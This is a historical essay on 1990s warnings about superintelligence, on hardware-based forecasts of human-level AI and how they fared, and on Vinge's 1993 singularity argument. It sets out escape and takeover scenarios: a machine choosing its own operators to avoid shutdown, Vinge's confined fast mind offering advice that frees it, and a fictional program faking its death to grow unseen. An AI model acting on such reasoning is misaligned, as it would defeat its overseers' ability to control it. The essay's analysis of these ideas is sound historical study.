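# Early warnings about superintelligence: the small group who raised them in the 1990s

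## What superintelligence meant, and who had warned of it before 1990

The early warnings about superintelligence came from a few dozen people who argued in the 1990s that machines far more intelligent than humans could arrive within their lifetimes. Most worked outside mainstream research in artificial intelligence (AI). They included a novelist, an inventor, several philosophers and a self-taught teenager. Some thought the machines might end the human race. Others looked forward to them, and many held both views at once or moved from one to the other.

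Much of the discussion took place by email, especially on the mailing list of the Extropians, a libertarian and technologically optimistic group that formed around the magazine *Extropy*. The Extropians were transhumanists, who believed that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. One member of the list, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founded the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. Another, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, became founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005. Much of the present research on keeping advanced AI from harming people grew out of their work. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces this history and describes most of the thinking before the millennium as "extremely speculative".

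### Superintelligence and human-level AI

Bostrom gave the group a working definition while he was still a doctoral student at the London School of Economics. He called a superintelligence "any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field" in *FAQ*, a message to the Extropians list on 4 August 1998. He counted wisdom, scientific creativity and social skill among the fields. A chess program that beats every grandmaster therefore doesn't qualify. Neither does human-level AI, now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can handle the full range of tasks a human mind can. Such a system might do the work of an ordinary accountant or nurse and still fall well short of the best physicists. How quickly a machine would go from human-level AI to superintelligence became one of the questions that divided the group.

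Bostrom left open how a superintelligence would be built and whether it would be conscious. It might be a conventional program, a neural network, a web of linked computers or a human brain with extra circuitry. He distinguished two grades. Weak superintelligence is a humanlike mind that runs faster, such as a sped-up upload (a copy of a human mind in a computer). An upload running a thousand times faster than a brain would do almost three years of thinking in a day. Strong superintelligence is also better in quality. Speeding up a dog's brain would not make it equivalent to a human one, and some people suspected that other minds could surpass human minds by a similar gap. Bostrom allowed that the boundary might not be clear-cut.

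Bostrom wrote the definition as an entry in a list of questions and answers about transhumanism. He said superintelligence would be the last invention humans ever needed to make. The "big question" was how to raise the chances that it would benefit people and not harm them, and he thought answering it would take economists, military strategists and legislators as well as computer scientists. In the same entry he explained that transhumanists, who made up much of its first audience, tended to want to become superintelligences themselves, by gradually improving their brains or by uploading.

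### The warnings before 1990

Bostrom's line about the last invention was by then thirty-three years old, and the fear behind it was older. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, compiled a timeline of the relevant ideas up to 1993. It begins with the English writer Samuel Butler, who in 1863 proposed that people destroy every machine before the machines supplanted them.

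In lectures of 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that an automaton below a certain level of complexity can build only automata simpler than itself. Above that level, each could build one more complex than itself, and the process could become "explosive". He drew no conclusion about danger. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Burden et al. credit von Neumann with the term, though Ulam's sentence does not make clear which of the two men chose it. As Ulam reported it, the conversation did not concern intelligent machines. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who made the word famous, acknowledged this in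 *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He wrote that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, suggested in talks in 1951 that thinking machines, once built, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen each other's wits. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Even if people could restrain them by turning off the power at strategic moments, he thought, the species would feel humbled. He thought the danger, if it came at all, would probably come within the next thousand years. Scholars still disagree about how much he was joking.

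Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave a warning that did not depend on machines having superhuman intelligence. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what its makers put in, and that they must therefore always remain in charge of it. His counter-example was a checkers program that compared its past wins and losses, adjusted the weights in its strategy, and could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours. Speed made the problem worse, because people can correct a machine only if they understand in time what it is doing, and a fast machine may finish before they understand it.

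Wiener also worried about machines that do exactly what their instructions require. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Similarly, a machine that learned to fight from war games might win on points and sacrifice the nation if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted. Making the machine more intelligent would not easily solve the problem, because owners want a servant who is both clever and obedient, and Wiener thought that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Bostrom's later and more famous example, a machine that turns the whole Earth into a paperclip factory, closely resembles the bottle story.

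The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, combined the idea of a self-improving automaton with the problem of control several times before the version he is remembered for. In 1959 he wrote that a good enough machine could set about designing a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the result might be utopia or extermination. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) sketched a route. Engineers would begin with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and could then reach a human baby at many times the expense and a baby Newton for a little more. They would educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a larger and more economical design. Since a selfish machine might not wish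 to design its own replacement, Good suggested letting it improve itself, for instance by growing. He wanted there to be only one such "oracle" in the end, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He guessed the date would be 1978.

The famous version of the argument appeared in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep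 it under control".

Good's definition is narrower than Bostrom's because it covers only machines, but more demanding because it requires superiority in every intellectual activity. His argument requires only a machine that surpasses people at machine design, which would be enough to start the process of machines designing better machines. Whether that process would run away depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easy enough, and Good gives no argument on that point in the passage. In his proviso, Good expected the machine to tell people how to control it, so it would have to be docile before anyone knew how to keep it docile.

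People who quote the passage often leave out the proviso. Gizmodo pointed this out, and noted that they also often omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, for example, cuts the passage off just before the proviso, though it includes his estimate that such a machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. With both omissions restored, Good appears to have thought that the machine was necessary but might be uncontrollable.

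In 1970 he returned to the idea of cutting the power and explained why it might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who had no fear of losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. He concluded that people should watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians. He hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980 and called for an association on the subject, but no such association appeared until the 1990s.

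Several other entries in Muehlhauser's timeline come from fiction. Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) is about a program that spreads from computer to computer, finds ways to make itself more intelligent, and fakes its own death so it can grow in secret. Among non-fiction writers, Cade argued in 1966 that the major nations would have to hand their decisions to superhuman machines or submit to rivals that had done so. The physicist Gerald Feinberg asked in 1968 what long-term goals humanity should choose given such technologies, and the mathematician Ray Solomonoff calculated in 1985 how research might speed up after the first human-level machine. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, warned in a 1984 afterword to Vinge's *True Names* that people do not know their own wishes well enough to hand them safely to a powerful machine.

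Muehlhauser concluded that the ideas had developed gradually over many decades as they passed from one person to another. A commenter on the post objected that he had selected believers and ignored the sceptics, who were the great majority of qualified people. When Muehlhauser asked for published criticism from before 1993, the reply was that nobody bothers to rebut an idea until it becomes popular. That is probably right, so the lack of early rebuttals is not evidence that experts agreed with the ideas.

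For the people who became Extropians, the last important statement before Vinge's own was *Engines of Creation* (1986), by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. His main subject was nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that would build objects atom by atom. He added a physical means to Good's argument. Automated design systems could do engineering far faster than people, and molecular machines could quickly build the results, including copies of themselves. A lead in AI might therefore soon become power over the material world. Drexler treated thinking machines and self-copying devices as threats to life on Earth and proposed ways to confine them. He also promised abundance and long life, and readers took up the promise as eagerly as the warning. Robin Hanson, then a young researcher and later an economist, saw a draft in 1984. The roboticist Hans Moravec reviewed the book for *Technology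 Review* (Moravec's *Book Review*, October 1986).

### AI around 1990, and who took up the subject

AI researchers had more immediate problems. In the 1980s companies had spent heavily on expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules that engineers drew from interviews with specialists. Some were worth the expense, such as the one Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure customers' computer orders. But the rules were expensive to write and maintain, and a program that did well on its narrow subject could fail badly just outside it. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran much of this software collapsed, as cheaper general-purpose machines caught up. The Japanese government had started its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason, but the project wound down in 1992 far short of its more ambitious goals. Researchers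 called the slump an "AI winter".

In that climate a researcher had little to gain from talk of machines as clever as people, let alone cleverer. Funders remembered that some of the field's founders had predicted such machines within a generation. Researchers made their reputations on narrow problems with measurable results. Most also thought human-level machines were a very long way off, and nothing their programs could do in 1990 suggested otherwise. In 1965 Good had already found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made his point about what would happen after success. His remark appears in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a critical blog post on the paper.

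So the people who took up the question were mainly ones whose reputations did not depend on the profession's approval. Vinge taught at San Diego State University and sold novels. Bostrom and Max More, the editor of *Extropy*, were philosophers. Yudkowsky had no career to damage. But not all of them were outsiders. Moravec built robots at Carnegie Mellon University and published *Mind Children* (1988) with a university press, and Hugo de Garis worked on artificial brains in a Japanese laboratory.

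Many of the people who raised the early warnings were enthusiasts first. Moravec, More, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the mathematician Ben Goertzel wanted superintelligent machines to arrive, and Yudkowsky began by trying to hasten them. Even Vinge and de Garis, who wrote about extinction and war, were attracted to what they described. This affects how much weight to give their claims, because people who longed for superintelligence had a motive to believe it was near but much less of one to believe it would be deadly.

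| Name | Occupation in the 1990s | First relevant text | Attitude in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge | Mathematician, computer scientist and novelist | Column in *Omni*, 1983 | Divided; thought extinction possible |
| Hans Moravec | Roboticist | Article in *Analog*, 1979 | Welcoming |
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor and entrepreneur | *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, 1990 | Welcoming |
| Hugo de Garis | AI researcher | "What If AI Succeeds?", 1989 | Divided; feared a war over the machines |
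| Max More | Philosopher and magazine editor | "Transhumanism: Towards a Futurist Philosophy", 1990 | Welcoming |
| Robin Hanson | AI researcher, then social scientist | "If Uploads Come First", 1994 | Divided; expected upheaval, doubted a sudden leap |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy student | "Predictions from Philosophy?", 1997 | Divided |
| Ben Goertzel | Mathematician, then software entrepreneur | *The Structure of Intelligence*, 1993 | Welcoming |
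| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Self-taught writer and programmer, born 1979 | "Staring into the Singularity", 1996 | Welcoming; alarmed later |

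## When the machines would arrive: the estimates and how they have fared

Several people in the group published dates for human-level AI, and the best-known dates came from the same method. Forecasters estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to do the work of a human brain. They assumed that computer speeds would keep doubling at a steady rate from their current level, calculated when a machine would reach the required speed, and added some years for people to find the right software. In the 1990s, published estimates of the required speed differed by a factor of a thousand, and the allowance for software was little more than a guess.

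The doubling rate came from Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on microchips was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. By the 1990s people used his name for the growth of computer speed in general. Bostrom complained that nobody could say which doubling time the law meant, and he preferred to restate it as growth in computing power per dollar. Over ten years, speed grows about a thousandfold if it doubles every 12 months, but only about a hundredfold if it doubles every 18 months.

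### Moravec's retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the one piece of nervous tissue whose job he knew how to program. The retina, at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement before passing the image to the brain. Moravec had spent his career getting robots to do the same with video.

Moravec estimated that the retina makes a million edge or motion detections about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need to run a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), to match a retina. The whole brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he multiplied by that ratio and got 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second.

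The multiplication is the doubtful part. Moravec scaled by volume, but he also gave the number of nerve cells as about 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by cells would put the brain at 10^12 ops, which the fastest supercomputer had already reached when he wrote. His own figures thus allow answers a hundredfold apart. An error of that size would shift the forecast by only seven to ten years at the doubling rates of the time, because a factor of a hundred is fewer than seven doublings.

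Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer, about one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, which would make the two about equal, as they were. This is weak support for his figure, because he had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency and a different guess would have supported a different figure.

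By this estimate, the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of the power of a human mind, and their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough. Moravec did not expect anyone to use them for AI. He argued that nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available cheaply, and that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when the computers serving as their brains cost about $1,000. He plotted the computing power that $1,000 had bought in each year since 1900 and found that the doubling time had shrunk from two years after World War II to about 12 months in the late 1990s. When he extended the curve, it reached the brain's estimated computing power in the 2020s.

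He expected readers to object that chips were about to hit physical limits. Engineers had written the same thing in the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip approached 3 micrometres, and in the two decades since, progress had sped up. He wrote that research laboratories had already had solutions, which companies adopted when they needed them.

### Bostrom's range

Bostrom used Moravec's figure as his lower bound and calculated an upper bound from the number of connections in the brain. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998), he assumed that the brain has 10^11 neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses (the junctions where it passes signals to other cells), and that each synapse carries about 100 signals a second of perhaps 5 bits each. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17 ops. He thought the true value could hardly be much higher and might be much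 lower, since large groups of neurons often fire together and so duplicate each other's work. A December 1997 draft (Bostrom 1997) has the same figures and dates.

His starting point was the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 ops. The waiting time follows from one formula:

years to wait = doubling time in years × log2(brain's ops ÷ current computer's ops)

For the upper bound, 10^17 divided by 1.5 × 10^12 is about 67,000, or 16 doublings. These take 16 years at the faster rate and 24 at the slower, so the machine should arrive around the start of 2014 or 2022. Bostrom gave 2015 and 2024. The difference probably comes from rounding, since his unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17 requires 17.3 doublings, which gives the years he printed. For the lower bound, the ratio is 67, or about six doublings, which gives 2004 or 2007; Bostrom wrote "between 2004 and 2008".

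These dates were for the best machine in the world. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers would have computers that fast to experiment with. He also thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012, so the dates for his upper bound were later than he trusted the trend to hold.

Bostrom saw that the lower bound, 10^14 ops, also had a problem. It allows each neuron only 1,000 operations a second, too few to simulate a real one, so it assumes that programmers can replace groups of a thousand neurons with something simpler that does the same job. But they might learn how to do this only by studying a working artificial brain, which would be too late to help build the first one.

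Kurzweil's figure fell between the two. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020.

### How the hardware dates fared

| Forecaster | Brain's computing power | Machine that would match it | Forecast | Outcome |
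|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 ops | $1,000 computer | 2020s | About 2020, at low precision |
| Bostrom, lower bound | 10^14 ops | Fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 | By October 2005 |
| Bostrom, upper bound | 10^17 ops | Fastest supercomputer | 2015–2024 | 2018 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 ops | $1,000 computer | About 2020 | Missed by a factor of more than 100 |

In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 ops, passing Moravec's estimate. On the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by their speed on a standard problem, China's Sunway TaihuLight fell just short of the upper bound of 10^17 in June 2016, and the American machine Summit passed it in 2018. Speed had doubled about every 15 months since 1997, midway between Bostrom's two assumptions. The Japanese computer Fugaku exceeded even his unrounded figure in 2020, still within the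 forecast range.

Cheap machines are harder to score, since a modern graphics chip runs several times faster if it is allowed to work with less exact numbers. Neural networks tolerate inexact numbers well. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a graphics card that went on sale in 2020 for $699, can do about 1.2 × 10^14 such operations per second, so Moravec's date holds up if one counts generously. Kurzweil's does not on any count. (The programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, graded Kurzweil's technology forecasts in general at 7% accuracy, against the 86% that Kurzweil claims.)

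It was far from obvious that the trend would hold for so long, and some Extropians said so at the time. In December 1996 Sullivan posted *PREDICTION* to their mailing list, recommending an old article by the writer G. Harry Stine to anyone who liked to attach dates to the Singularity. In 1961 Stine had plotted the top speed of human travel and extended the curve, which became infinite in 1982. The actual top speed levelled off. The example came up again ten months later in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, a reply in a debate on the same list. When one participant predicted "a big wall in computer technology" within ten years, another answered "Yawn" and listed the technologies that would get round it.

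Both were partly right. The clock speed of individual processors did rise more slowly from the mid-2000s, but manufacturers kept increasing total computing power by running more processors in parallel, as Bostrom had anticipated in a postscript of August 2000. In the same postscript, he expected a Blue Gene computer to exceed 10^15 operations per second by around 2005, about four times what IBM had achieved by October 2005.

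### From hardware to software

By June 2018 a computer existed that matched the highest of the published estimates of the brain's computing power, but human-level AI had not arrived with it. AI could beat the best human players at Go, and on standard tests it could label photographs and transcribe speech about as well as people. No program could hold a long and sensible conversation or do an ordinary office job. In the same month OpenAI published the first of its GPT language models, which needed separate training for each kind of task.

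Moravec expected machine intelligence to follow soon after the hardware, because performance in his own field, robotics, had kept pace with the computers that researchers could afford. With 1 MIPS a robot could follow a white line, with 10 it could track a complicated grey patch, and with 100 it could follow a road. Programs for reading print and recognising speech had improved in the same way. He attributed the long stagnation before 1990 to funding, which shrank as fast as computers became cheaper. Researchers went from ten-million-dollar machines in the 1960s to ten-thousand-dollar workstations in the late 1980s, so AI research stayed at about 1 MIPS, the power of an insect's brain. Bostrom adopted this argument and concluded that the failures of the 1970s and 1980s were no evidence against later success.

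The argument is sound but limited. If early AI had too little computing power, its failures do not show that the goal is impossible, but computing power may not have been the only thing missing. Moravec's own examples stopped at vision tasks requiring 10,000 MIPS, one ten-thousandth of his figure for a brain.

Bostrom treated software separately. In the 1997 draft, he wrote that if the only way forward were to type knowledge into a computer by hand, as the CYC project had done for over a decade, it would not be absurd to believe that human-level AI would never come. He preferred to copy the way the brain learns. This required a learning rule, a suitable initial structure and sensory input, which cameras and microphones would provide.

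The initial structure worried him more, because evolution might have spent millions of years wiring each ability into the brain separately. But he cited evidence against this. When researchers redirected the visual input of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part learned to process images. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across regions, and even across species. This suggested that the cortex was a general-purpose learning system, which would leave neuroscientists comparatively little to discover. His "wild guess" was that they would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012.

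This part of the forecast was half right. A general learning method with a great deal of computing power was enough for large advances. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which turned the field towards such methods. But AlexNet's designers used backpropagation rather than a learning rule copied from the brain. Backpropagation is an algorithm that works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Bostrom had written in 1998 that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons and scaled badly beyond that, but developers now use it to train the largest language models.

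The 1990s method also left out the computing needed to train a mind, because the figure for the brain covers only the speed needed to run one. Moravec suggested that large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those in the robots, would learn from big collections of examples, and that the manufacturer would then copy the results into every robot. AI companies now work in much this way. But Moravec mentioned this as an advantage robots would have over animals, which must each learn for themselves, and did not include the computing needed for training in his estimate.

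Vinge was more cautious about software than either of them. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he expected "lots of false starts and experimentation", and thought that self-aware machines would probably appear only after computers were substantially more powerful than the brain. Events since 2018 fit his view better than the idea that software would be ready when the hardware was.

Bostrom conceded some of the difficulty in later postscripts. In 2005 he reported that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred, although the hardware for his lower bound now existed. He also described the Blue Brain project in Switzerland, which aimed to simulate a small column of cortex in fine biological detail. Simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would need about 2 × 10^19 ops, a hundred times his supposed upper bound. That bound holds only if most of the detail is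 unnecessary, as he had always assumed.

In March 2008 Bostrom explained that he had deliberately used the word "case" in the paper's abstract, which describes "the case for believing" that superhuman AI will arrive in the first third of the century. He said that one could also make a case against, and he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. Many readers had probably taken the paper as a prediction. He did not say what probability he would have given in 1997, so it is unclear whether he had become more doubtful or had only made his doubts explicit.

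### The forecasts of 1995

The Extropians put dates on other technologies as well as machine intelligence. In 1995 seven of them, including Drexler and the computer scientist Nick Szabo, estimated when a list of future technologies would arrive, among them unlimited human lifespans and self-reproducing machines that would consume asteroids. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok graded these forecasts nearly three decades later. His *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (2023) introduces the results and a longer essay on the group's archived discussions.

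Drexler came last of the seven. He expected that by 2026 people would have built the general-purpose assemblers his nanotechnology called for, would be able to revive patients frozen after death, and would have uploaded human minds. The year is almost over and none of this has happened. A defender has argued that if most of it came within the next thirty years, Drexler would have been wrong by only a factor of two, which would still be impressive for such radical ideas. That may be generous, but in *Engines of Creation* he correctly predicted a worldwide hypertext system within a decade, when very few people imagined one.

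Seven people are too few for firm conclusions about the group's judgement, but the comparison with the computing forecasts is useful. Moravec had a century of data on the price of computation, and he and Bostrom predicted hardware to within a few years. There was no such data for assemblers, revival or uploading. Drexler had shown, at most, that physics permits such things, but he still gave dates. Bostrom warned in 1998 that studies of physical feasibility show at best what will happen if people want it to, not when. Nobody in the 1990s had a measure of progress towards software for human-level AI either, so Bostrom's fifteen-year guess deserves about as much trust as the forecasts of 1995. If it was also too short by a factor of two, the knowledge would arrive in 2027.

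### Where the dates stand now

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and four years of his window remain. His essay also opens with the stronger claim that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023. Bostrom's estimate, the first third of the century, runs to 2033. Some Extropians in the late 1990s gave a date of about 2027 for the Singularity. By 2014 people more often gave 2045.

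Some present-day forecasters have returned to the earlier year. The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over all programming at a leading company and then progress to superintelligence during 2027. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than a team of the world's best researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, though he required an intellect to be "much smarter" than the best human brains.

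Their main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR had spent eleven weeks studying the AI company Anthropic, using internal data and staff interviews. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *前OpenAI研究员改口*, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on an index combining many tests until October 2025, and have gained about 29 a year since. That is a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Eighty per cent of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7, so Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7.

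If that is right, machines have begun to help design better machines enough to matter, as Good predicted in 1965. But the 80% is a guess, as METR said. METR also judged that faster growth in training hardware could not explain the change, but it removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its report, so outsiders cannot check one of the main alternative explanations.

Lifland and colleagues extended the trend in several ways. A straight-line projection of recent progress gave a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave the middle of 2028, though such estimates may be too optimistic. When the group kept only the runs of its own mathematical model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027. The projections draw on overlapping evidence about the same few companies, so their agreement is weaker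 support than it appears. The model had also failed an important test, because less than three months earlier even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at under 4%. The group was still unsure why, and warned that it had published in haste and might have made errors.

These forecasters have a large advantage over Moravec and Bostrom because they can extrapolate what AI systems do instead of how fast computers run. But they still have to decide where on the curve the goal lies. Until recently the group relied on METR's "time horizon", the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what time horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would. Bostrom similarly could not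 say whether a mind needs 10^14 ops or 10^17. In August the group switched to extrapolating the measured speed-up of programmers' work, which at least has a more natural end point.

The AI Futures Project's dates have also moved a great deal in one year. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than its earlier model had. Two months later, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In the spring, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the programming date about a year and a half earlier. The August update changed little. METR's report came next and, by the group's reckoning, put AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of the scenario.

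Other people revised their views after the same report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026), a survey of the reactions, lists many sceptics as well as converts. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and has called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, the last year of Vinge's window.

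## Vernor Vinge's 1993 argument and the objections to it

The hardware forecasts concerned the arrival of machines as capable as people, but Vinge was more interested in what would happen next. He presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held on 30 and 31 March 1993. *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter. The paper contains no equations, and its references include both computer science and science fiction.

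Vinge argued that technology would soon produce intelligence greater than that of humans, which would speed up further progress, including progress in making intelligence. Competition would keep anyone from stopping the process, nobody would be able to keep the results safely confined, and people might not survive. Any one of these claims could be wrong even if the others were right, and over the next few years Vinge's readers challenged most of them.

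### Four routes and a runaway

Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up" with it, or a large network might do so together with its users. People might become so closely connected to their computers that they would count as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the brain itself. He took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since only one has to work. But he also wrote that the first three depend largely on better hardware, so a failure to improve it would block all three. In notes from 2003, printed in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 2013), he added that the biological route also depends on hardware, though indirectly.

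Vinge argued for the runaway by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests a design by whether the animals that have it survive. People can imagine the result of an action before they try it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as large a step beyond people as people are beyond other animals. These machines would also create still more intelligent ones, on a shorter time scale. He thought developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come in the next century.

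Vinge credited Good with this idea, the intelligence explosion, but thought Good had missed its most disturbing consequence. A machine of that kind would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

Vinge chose the word "singularity" because he expected existing models of the world to fail at that point. He had met this problem as a novelist, when writers who tried to work out in detail where technology would lead began to feel "an opaque wall across the future" that was no longer millions of years away. He expected some warning signs, such as the automation of increasingly high-level jobs until technological unemployment became real. He thought the event itself might still surprise even the researchers who caused it, who would say they had only been adjusting some parameters.

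The analogy shows that faster ways of testing ideas have mattered a great deal in the past. Like Good's argument, it doesn't show that the process would keep going.

### Bans, locks and rules

Vinge wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government in the world understands the threat and is in deadly fear of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first. This assumes that rivals could evade a ban and would want to. Two governments that both expected a superintelligent machine to destroy them would have good reason to agree not to build it, provided each could check on the other. Vinge did not discuss that possibility.

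Drexler had proposed surrounding superhuman machines with physical barriers or binding them with rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge described this as Good's machine "with a dose of caution" and thought neither method would work.

Vinge argued against relying on physical barriers to contain a superintelligence with a thought experiment in which you are confined to your house, with only a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your time, he argued, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. At that ratio, a year of your thinking takes about half a minute outside, and one eight-hour working day gives you about 900 years.

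The prisoner in this story is faster than a person but no cleverer, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would be better in kind, a distinction he illustrated with a speeded-up dog. Bostrom made the same distinction five years later with his two grades of superintelligence. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence imagined the weak kind, and that the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow the Singularity.

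The prisoner escapes only if he wants to and his masters act on advice they can't fully check. They could refuse such advice, but they would lose much of the benefit of having him. So the case against confinement, like the case against bans, depends on how much owners would risk to stay ahead of their competitors.

Vinge objected on the same basis to rules like the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. He argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would produce a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous model. He still called the dream wonderful, imagining a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities that could grant every safe wish and have 99.9% of its time free. His objection is sound where safety reduces ability. But owners also want a machine to do what they ask, and some kinds of control make it more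 useful, so competition need not always work against safety.

Vinge wrote that the outcome could be "pretty bad". The physical extinction of the human race was one possibility, though he did not think it was necessarily the most frightening. He pointed to the many ways people treat animals, and suggested that superhuman beings might use minds of about human ability as parts of machines or of larger minds. These might be the nearest thing to humans left. Some might do nothing but process signals, while others might be very like people, but with a single-minded dedication that today would put them in a mental hospital.

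Vinge countered this with a rule he remembered from Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Most of his friends did not believe in the rule, because it is hard to say what the stronger party gains by following it. He gave no probabilities for extinction or any other outcome.

### Amplifying people instead

Vinge did think people had some influence over how superintelligence arose. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can start, and thought whoever starts it may be able to choose where. He preferred to start with what he called intelligence amplification, or IA, which meant improving people with computers and networks instead of building a separate mind.

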